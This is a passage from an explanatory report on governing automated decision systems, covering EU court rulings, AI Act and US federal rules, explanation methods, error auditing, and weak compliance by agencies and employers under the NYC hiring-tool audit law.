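A company that calculates scores can fall under the article even if its customers make the final decisions, according to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret and pointed out that lenders made the actual decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Here, a low score led banks to refuse a loan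 in almost all cases. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

An official's signature therefore doesn't settle whether a decision is automated. If officials at the benefits office refused nearly every claimant with a low score, a court could well find that the score determined the outcome. But the judgment set no percentage for this, and because it concerned a score from an outside company, it is less clear how it applies to an office that scores its own claimants.

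A second case concerned how much a person may learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. The explanation she received was misleading. According to the judgment, reproduced in the legal database BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal details "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit, although its assessment had led the operator to turn her down. An expert for the Vienna court thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor, and other scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check her own.

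The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, explains that a company using automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the person an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The judgment adds that a complicated system does not excuse a company from explaining, and that a national court could accept an explanation of how different data would have changed the result. The person has a separate right to see the data and check that it is correct. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

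These rules may change. The European Commission's proposal to simplify EU digital law would have moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member states had apparently dropped this change from their first compromise text. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports that negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission come next (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

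### Decisions that a person makes with a system's help

Most of the deployers described so far involve a person in the decision, and the AI Act gives the people affected some rights in those cases too. Under Article 26(11), in the European Commission's edition, deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when such a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. The notice should include the system's intended purpose and the type of decision, according to a recital that Mishcon de Reya reprints. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

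AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which shows no changes from the July amendment, adds a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

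The notice duty starts on 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amended timetable in Osborne Clarke's edition supports that reading. But a deployer could argue, as with incident reporting, that the right has no effect until the high-risk rules apply. Meanwhile, deployers can learn how to answer requests for an explanation from the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for Austria's social affairs ministry.

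Under the EU AI Act, patients at the hospital would not have the right to notice or the right to an explanation while the tool only marks scans. They might gain both rights if the hospital used the tool to order the night queue, because that use could bring it under Annex III. The hospital can tell patients about the tool even when the Act doesn't require it.

For US federal agencies, Vought's memorandum requires timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies may adapt an existing appeals process, which should not place unnecessary burdens on people. None of the seven minimum practices requires an agency to tell someone that it used AI. People in pilots exempt from these practices may be told more, because the agency must let them opt in or out where possible, with enough notice to choose.

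| What the person needs | GDPR, solely automated decisions | AI Act, Annex III systems | M-25-21, high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know about the system | Notice when the organisation obtains the data, and on request | Notice under Article 26(11) | No general duty |
| The main reasons | Procedure and principles actually applied | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | No specific duty |
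| Correct data | Rights of access and correction | Not in Articles 26(11) or 86 | No specific duty |
| A person who can change the result | Human intervention and a right to contest | Not in Articles 26(11) or 86 | Human review and appeal, when appropriate |
| An answer in time | Usually one month, or three for complex requests | No time limit in Article 86 | "Timely", with no number |

A month is too long for a job applicant to wait if the employer fills the post in two weeks. A deployer should set its own deadline according to when the harm becomes hard to undo, and suspend the decision if it cannot meet that deadline.

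### Explaining one refusal

Suppose a lender's network estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and the lender accepts anyone who scores 80% or more. One applicant has €9,000 of debt and started her job four months ago. The lender compares her with a reference applicant who has €3,000 of debt and five years in the job but is otherwise identical.

| Debt | Time in job | Score | Result |
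|---|---|---|---|
| €9,000 | 4 months | 62% | Refused |
| €3,000 | 4 months | 86% | Accepted |
| €9,000 | 5 years | 84% | Accepted |
| €3,000 | 5 years | 90% | Accepted |

A feature attribution divides the 28-point gap between 90% and 62% among the inputs. A common method, Shapley values, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. Raising the reference applicant's debt first lowers the output by 6 points (90 to 84), and raising it after changing time in the job lowers the output by 24 (86 to 62), so debt is assigned the average, 15. Time in the job is assigned 13, the average of 4 and 22.

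The applicant learns that both facts mattered about equally, and she may notice that the lender has her debt wrong. A smaller debt would have raised her score from 62 to 86, but she might add the 15 points listed for debt to her 62, get 77, and conclude that this would not have been enough. Most of the drop in her score comes from the combination of debt and a new job, which a list of separate contributions can't show. The contributions also depend on the reference applicant. If that applicant were equally new in the job, debt would get 24 points and the job none.

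A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell a rejected applicant, "We would have accepted you if your debt had been €3,000." Anyone with access to the version of the network the lender used can test that claim by changing the debt and running the network again. The explanation also gives the applicant something definite to dispute or aim for.

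However, the lender chooses which counterfactuals to report. If a different postcode would also have got her accepted, a lender that mentioned only the debt would be telling the truth but omitting possible evidence of discrimination. The explanation also doesn't guarantee that she will be accepted next time if she pays off the debt. Using her savings to do so would change another input, and the lender may have retrained the network by then.

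Both methods are harder to apply to a real deep network. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion combinations of the applicant's values and the reference values, so software usually estimates the attributions from a sample. Some combinations describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the job, and the network's outputs for them mean little. The smallest change that reverses a refusal may be a €40 difference in debt, which is accurate but barely explains the refusal. For a head scan, the smallest change that reverses the result may be many scattered alterations too faint to see.

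Better software may not remove the conflict between giving a complete explanation and giving one people can understand. A complete explanation of a network's output would include the whole calculation, which nobody could follow, and any explanation short enough to follow leaves some of it out. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would show only how the network scored a loan applicant, and the network could still be wrong about whether she would repay.

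*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, the lender should send her the data it used, two or three counterfactuals it has tested, and the name of someone who can reopen the case. It should also give the regulator its tests on postcode, age and sex, because one applicant can't detect a pattern from her own refusal.

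### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

A small number of appeals doesn't show that a system makes few mistakes, though managers may read it that way. Suppose the benefits office refuses 5,000 claims a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 2% of the others do, the office gets 100 appeals that deserve to succeed and 80 that don't. A panel that decides them all correctly overturns 2% of the year's refusals, which is far below the true error rate of 20%, and 56% of the appeals, which is far above it.

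If q is the share of refusals that are wrong and a is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, then

share of refusals overturned = q × a

The office can count overturned refusals, but it can't work out how often it wrongly refuses people without knowing what share of them appeal. It has no record of whether the people who never appealed were wrongly refused. If it made the appeal form longer, fewer people would appeal and the count of overturned refusals would fall, even if its decisions were no better.

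Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 500 of the wrongly refused claimants speak the office's language well and 16% of them appeal, while the other 500 struggle with it and only 4% appeal. The panel corrects 80 errors in the first group and 20 in the second. Someone who counted only corrected errors would conclude that fluent speakers suffer four times as many errors, although the office wrongly refused 500 people in each group.

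A random audit avoids this bias because it can select cases whether or not the claimant complained. Experienced officials could decide 400 randomly chosen refusals again, without seeing the score or the first decision. If they found 80 wrong, the estimated error rate for refusals would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 24%, or 800 to 1,200 people wrongly refused a year. At 15 minutes a claim, the audit would take 100 hours, plus time to ask claimants for missing documents. The office should also sample approved claims, since few people appeal against being paid too much, and take extra cases from small groups.

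Appeals are still worth studying, because a claimant may describe a fault that the auditors weren't looking for. When an appeal or an audit exposes an error in the tool, the office should search for everyone else the error affected, including people who never complained.

Auditing is harder when a refusal prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. A lender can check whether its data about a refused applicant were accurate, but it can't observe whether she would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of people just below its threshold to learn how many repay, and accept the losses.

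### Whether to use a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations should use interpretable models where they can instead of explaining complex ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. A refused applicant can't tell whether hers is one of those cases. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up points, needs no separate explanation because people can follow its calculation.

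Rudin also disputes the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. She reports that when the inputs are meaningful, such as income and debt, and the data are carefully prepared, complex models often have little or no advantage. Her best-known example is a few rules using age, sex and past offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool for American courts that may draw on more than 130 factors. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

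In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London replies that medicine has long relied on treatments that doctors could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and testing showed that it did. On this view, a patient with a bleed benefits more from a well-tested tool than from one that doctors can interpret but that misses more bleeds. If an interpretable head-scan tool had a sensitivity of 85% instead of 90%, it would leave 50 more bleeds a year unmarked.

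London's argument is strongest for images, because no short rule over millions of brightness values is likely to recognise a bleed. It is weaker for credit and benefits, where the inputs are already meaningful and the affected person can often correct them. The argument also depends on real testing, which many products lack. Rudin's rule allows the more accurate head-scan network, so Rudin and London disagree less than they seem to. They still disagree about how often an equally good readable model exists and how hard an organisation must look for one.

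When the readable model is slightly worse, its clarity may make up the difference. Suppose the lender's network refuses 200 people a year who would have repaid, and a scorecard with the same loan losses refuses 220. Both leave the same number of people wrongly refused if the scorecard's clearer reasons help 20 more people, about 9% of the 220, get their refusals reversed. That is a lot to expect if only one in ten wrongly refused people appeals. But staff who find a bad rule in a scorecard can correct it for everyone, including those who never appealed.

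The lender can't judge whether any extra accuracy from the network justifies the loss of readability without building the scorecard. Before it buys a network for decisions about people, it should test a serious, readable alternative on the same cases and record the difference in errors, so that whoever approves the network knows how much accuracy it adds.

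## Who decides, and whether the requirements are followed

A lender that has compared its network with a readable scorecard still needs someone to choose between them. If the manager who wants the network decides, the comparison may have little influence, because that manager may already have promised savings from the network. The lender therefore needs a set procedure for such decisions and a way to check that staff follow it.

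### From inventory to decision

The organisation starts with an inventory that lists each system's purpose, version, supplier, owner and latest approval. Asking departments what they use won't produce a complete list. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that three years after a critical audit, New York City's government still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools. Staff compiling the list can also check purchase records, card payments and network logs, where a recruiter's subscription to an office assistant may appear.

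Every system needs one named person as its owner, with the authority to limit or stop it. The owner prepares the case for using the system, and someone outside the owner's team reviews that case. The reviewer shouldn't report to the owner or gain from the purchase, and should send any objections straight to the person who decides whether to use the system. A council too small to have such a reviewer could arrange with a neighbouring council to review each other's cases.

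Governments differ on who should decide. In its memorandum for US agencies, OMB wants risks accepted at the lowest appropriate level, preferably by an official who answers for the programme's results. Large agencies must also have a governance board, chaired at deputy secretary level, with members from offices such as budget, law, privacy and civil rights. In Canada, systems with higher stakes need approval from a higher level. An assistant deputy minister approves systems at Levels I and II, the head of the department approves Level III, and the Treasury Board, outside the department, approves Level IV (Friedler and Selbst, 2025, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*).

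An official close to the work understands the consequences of errors, but may also get the credit if the system saves money. A senior official has less to gain from any one system, but can't read 40 files a month properly. Canada's arrangement reserves senior officials' time for the cases that need it, but it depends on the score being right. The mitigation points that moved the benefits tool down to Level II would also have removed the need for the department head's approval.

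The hospital's record of its decision might look like this.

| Field | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| System | Head-scan tool, version 3.2, second setting |
| Owner | Lead radiologist |
| Reviewers | A doctor from another department; a statistician from a neighbouring hospital |
| Decision | Approved with limits by the medical director |
| Limits | Emergency and ward patients only; no ordering of the queue; no scans taken after brain surgery |
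| Reasons | Sensitivity met the 90% limit in every age group; the pilot found no increase in missed bleeds |
| Unresolved objection | The pilot was too short to show whether radiologists will start to skim unmarked scans |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the vendor changes the version or the hospital replaces a scanner |

The record should include the objection, even though the director overruled it, because the owner can use it to decide what to measure before the approval expires. By then, second readings of one scan in ten will have covered about 100 bleeds, enough to estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within about six percentage points. If nobody renews the approval, staff should turn the tool off, because a reminder alone would leave it running. The owner should begin the renewal a few months early so that staff don't have to turn off a useful tool just because a busy season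 delayed the paperwork.

The record should also include refusals and what evidence would change the decision. Otherwise another department may buy the same product a year later without knowing anyone had reviewed it.

### Waivers

Sometimes an organisation has good reason to keep using a system even though it can't meet one of its own requirements. A US agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice for a particular system if following it would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation", as quoted in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Agencies must report their waivers publicly.

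A private deployer can adopt a similar rule. Each waiver would cover one requirement for one system, give the reason, name a substitute safeguard and end on a fixed date. Someone other than the owner would approve it. The approver should also see what harm the waiver is likely to cause. Suppose two radiologists fall ill and the hospital wants to stop its second readings for four weeks. If the tool's sensitivity had just fallen from 90% to 80%, the pause would delay discovery of the drop by about four weeks, and the tool would leave about eight more bleeds unmarked in that time. The director might accept this or pay for outside readers instead.

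### What to secure in the purchase contract

Much of what the owner has to do depends on the vendor's cooperation, and a buyer has the most influence before signing.

| Subject | What the hospital should secure |
|---|---|
| Testing | The right to run the tool on its own scans before it commits to buy, to repeat the test after every update, and to share the results with other hospitals |
| Logs | Every score, mark, threshold and version number, in a format that the hospital can export and read without the vendor |
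| Changes | Advance notice, test results for the new version, and the option to stay on or return to the old one |
| Incidents | A contact at any hour, preservation of evidence, and help with the investigation within a fixed time |
| Patients' data | No use of the hospital's scans to train the vendor's other products without permission |
| Leaving | A way out without penalty if the tool fails the agreed limits, with the hospital's records intact |

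The last two rows adapt OMB's advice to federal agencies, which also urges them to avoid depending on a single vendor. A hospital may keep a poor tool if switching vendors would mean losing years of monitoring logs.

Some of these terms are compulsory for US agencies. A companion memorandum on buying AI, quoted by Friedler and Selbst, requires contracts to ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses. Around the end of September 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued a long-awaited standard clause for AI contracts. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some people who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

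### What a management standard covers

A vendor may answer a buyer's questions by sending a certificate. The best-known standard in this area, ISO/IEC 42001, gives organisations guidance on managing the AI systems they develop or use. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) group it with other guidance intended mainly for internal use. They also distinguish process audits, which examine a company's governance and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system can do.

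A certificate for a management standard is evidence about a vendor's processes. It may give a hospital some confidence that the vendor assigns responsibilities, keeps records and follows up complaints, but it doesn't show how many bleeds the tool will find on the hospital's scanners or how radiologists will respond to the marks. Two vendors with equally good procedures could sell tools with sensitivities of 95% and 75%. A buyer should check which products and parts of the company a certificate covers, and still ask for the test results.

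Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the standard has been published in the EU's Official Journal. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on providers' quality management systems, according to the European Parliament. The others were still in development. Following the published standard therefore creates no presumption that a provider's system is accurate or that people can oversee it properly.

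### How the US federal practices survived a change of president

The minimum practices for US agencies came out of about a decade of work by civil rights groups, researchers and officials. Friedler and Selbst treat 2014 as the turning point, when several of these groups began to seriously examine how data-driven systems could do harm. In October 2022 the White House science office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding white paper. A year later President Biden ordered OMB to write minimum practices based partly on the Blueprint, and OMB issued them in March 2024. Some sentences on testing are the same as in the Blueprint.

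President Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memorandum that April. The new version, M-25-21, is about a third shorter but keeps the definition of AI, the AI officers, the public inventories and the rule that agencies must stop any use that doesn't comply. It drops the duties to notify people harmed by a decision and to let people opt out, and it no longer contains the words "equity" or "bias". It also removes a wide range of education uses, such as detecting cheating, from the list of uses presumed to need the practices.

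Friedler and Selbst think so much survived because a large organisation needs something between general principles and daily work. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to predicting suicide risk among veterans, and OMB could not write separate rules for each. They also acknowledge other reasons. Some of the same officials served under both presidents, and laws from 2020 and 2022 already required OMB to issue guidance. One change of administration isn't enough evidence to tell which of these reasons mattered most. Friedler also has a personal interest, having helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the first memorandum.

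Because each agency judges its own risks, the practices were easy to keep but are also easy to follow badly. In the 2024 inventories, the Department of Veterans Affairs obtained extensions for almost all of its 145 uses that affected rights or safety, but wrote careful assessments for the rest. It admitted that its suicide-risk model's performance was getting worse and that clinicians might rely on the score too much. The Department of Justice took no extensions, but it listed the key risks as "None" for every system in use that it had to assess, including a gunshot detector known to raise false alerts.

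### What agencies did by the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline for M-25-21's practices.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reported full compliance | Labor; Veterans Affairs, which completed the new fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others |
| Claimed compliance, but with gaps in the inventory | NASA, whose one high-impact use still had no completed independent review |
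| Reclassified uses as not high-impact | Energy (two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot); the Environmental Protection Agency (a records system) |
| Listed no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation; Nuclear Regulatory Commission; Small Business Administration |
| Gave no answer and posted no updated inventory | Justice; Homeland Security; Health and Human Services; Transportation; Commerce |

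Agencies may have good reason to reclassify a use. An assistant that drafts emails probably shouldn't need the same safeguards as a tool that reads breast scans, and agencies may have labeled too many uses high-impact at first. But some of the classifications look doubtful. The Small Business Administration listed no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general said that it needed to classify its uses better and set up a governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Central offices can also press agencies to reclassify. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office told agencies in August that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, even though federal hiring is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses.

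Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), its border agency downgraded a system for confirming travellers' identities without giving a justification, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. Its immigration agency relabelled a licence plate reader as a pilot, which can exempt a system from the practices, although the reader had been in use since September 2025. The department retired two of the immigration agency's high-impact tools, one that scored how likely migrants were to abscond and one that screened CVs. It also moved an airport security tool into the high-impact class and described its safeguards, but declared an appeal process "not applicable".

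Almost no agency used a waiver. The one FedScoop describes excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the Department of Energy hadn't classed the tool as high-impact. The lack of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency can instead reclassify a system as not high-impact. A waiver removes one safeguard and leaves a public record, while reclassification removes them all and may leave no public record. An organisation that copies the federal system should make such a reclassification at least as hard to obtain as a waiver, by requiring a written reason and an independent reviewer and keeping the old entries on file.

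Agencies reported all of this evidence themselves. An agency may fill in the monitoring field even if nobody looks at the results, or leave it blank despite having done work it hasn't published.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

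These figures don't show that 95% of those employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Compliance with the duty to post an audit was 100% if the law covered only the 14 employers that posted one, but 7% if it covered 200 of the 267. Public websites don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

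The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. An employer may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, may have put the documents where the students didn't look, or may send its notices by email, which the law allows. Other employers may not know about the law, may still be waiting for an auditor, or may have decided not to publish their audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the others had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of cleaners or warehouse staff.

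The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of the 386 ratios between groups' selection or scoring rates fell below 0.8, the usual warning level in American employment law. Auditors told the same researchers in interviews that many tools on the market would fail that test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit breaks the city's law, but publishing a bad one could help an applicant sue for discrimination, and the maximum fine of $1,500 a day may look cheap by comparison. Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios, most often those for indigenous groups, because the groups were too small.

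The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have asked employers directly, but the State Comptroller found its enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Those 17 are not proven violations, but differences of interpretation don't easily explain such a large gap.

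Enforcement may now get tougher. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division under a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Legislators elsewhere could avoid much of the problem by requiring employers to tell a regulator whenever they decide that a tool is outside the law, and why, so that the regulator knows which employers to question.

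### What the controls cost

The hospital's two most time-consuming checks are probably the test on its own scans, which takes about 128 hours of radiologists' time, and second readings of one scan in ten, which take 167 hours a year. At 20,000 scans a year, these checks average about 53 seconds a scan in the first year and 30 seconds after that. If the marks led to all 45 extra diagnoses a year possible at the first setting, the first year's checking would take less than seven hours per extra diagnosis.

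The objection that testing takes too much time is much stronger for a small organisation, because a reliable test has to be just as large when there are fewer patients. A clinic that makes 1,000 head scans a year would need the same 128 hours for its test. A second radiologist could read all of those scans in 83 hours without any tool. The clinic is probably better off without the tool unless it can share a test or rely on a published study.

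A large organisation can save the most time by deciding which systems need a full review. About 16% of the uses that US agencies reported in 2024 affected rights or safety, according to FedScoop. Suppose an organisation has 250 systems, a short screening takes one hour and a full review takes 60 hours. Fully reviewing every system would take 15,000 hours, but screening them all and fully reviewing 16% would take 2,650. The saving depends on people screening honestly, so someone should recheck a sample of the systems that didn't get a full review.

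Some organisations may find even the essential checks too expensive. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) quotes an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture who blamed staff cuts. If an agency approved a system on the condition that a person would review its decisions, and then cut that person's job, the reasons for the approval no longer hold. The agency could restrict the system to decisions that are easy to reverse, have people review only the uncertain cases, or stop using it. It shouldn't count the reviewer's salary as a saving from AI until it has shown that the system works without one.

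### Internal review and outside assurance

Internal reviewers work for the organisation that wants the system, and may expect to stay there for years. Critics of self-assessment would predict the Department of Justice's "None". But Veterans Affairs recorded its model's faults under the same memorandum, so internal review can work where managers want to know the answer. Insiders can also see the data, talk to the night staff and stop a bad purchase early more easily than outsiders can.

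Kim and colleagues propose a method for outside reviewers that borrows from accounting. In their terms, an audit mostly checks a system's results after release, while assurance also examines how people built and run the system, and can start before release. The reviewer interviews everyone from managers to the people affected, compares the answers and documents with a scale of good practice, and recommends improvements. The researchers tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They found specific problems in both systems, and the experts were broadly positive about the method. But the researchers ran both trials themselves and didn't test whether systems with better processes do less harm.

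Outside reviewers have weaknesses too. Under New York's law, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract is not fully independent. Often neither of them can see how the vendor's software works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore examine different things. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution in which both outside auditors and the companies they inspected reported false data.

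An organisation can get much of the benefit of outside review by having an outsider repeat a random sample of its internal reviews without seeing the original verdicts. The Comptroller did something close to this in New York. Suppose the organisation with 250 systems carries out 40 full reviews and eight of them miss something serious. If an outsider repeats eight chosen at random, the sample has about an 86% chance of including at least one of the faulty reviews. At 60 hours per review, the sample takes 480 hours, compared with 2,400 for all 40. The board should hire the outsider, since a system's owner has a reason to pick a lenient one.

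Having an outsider repeat only a sample of the organisation's reviews isn't enough for a system that could kill people or wrongly cut off their income, because the sample might miss a faulty review. The organisation should pay for a full outside review of any such system before release, and give the reviewer the same access to data, logs and staff as its own reviewers have.
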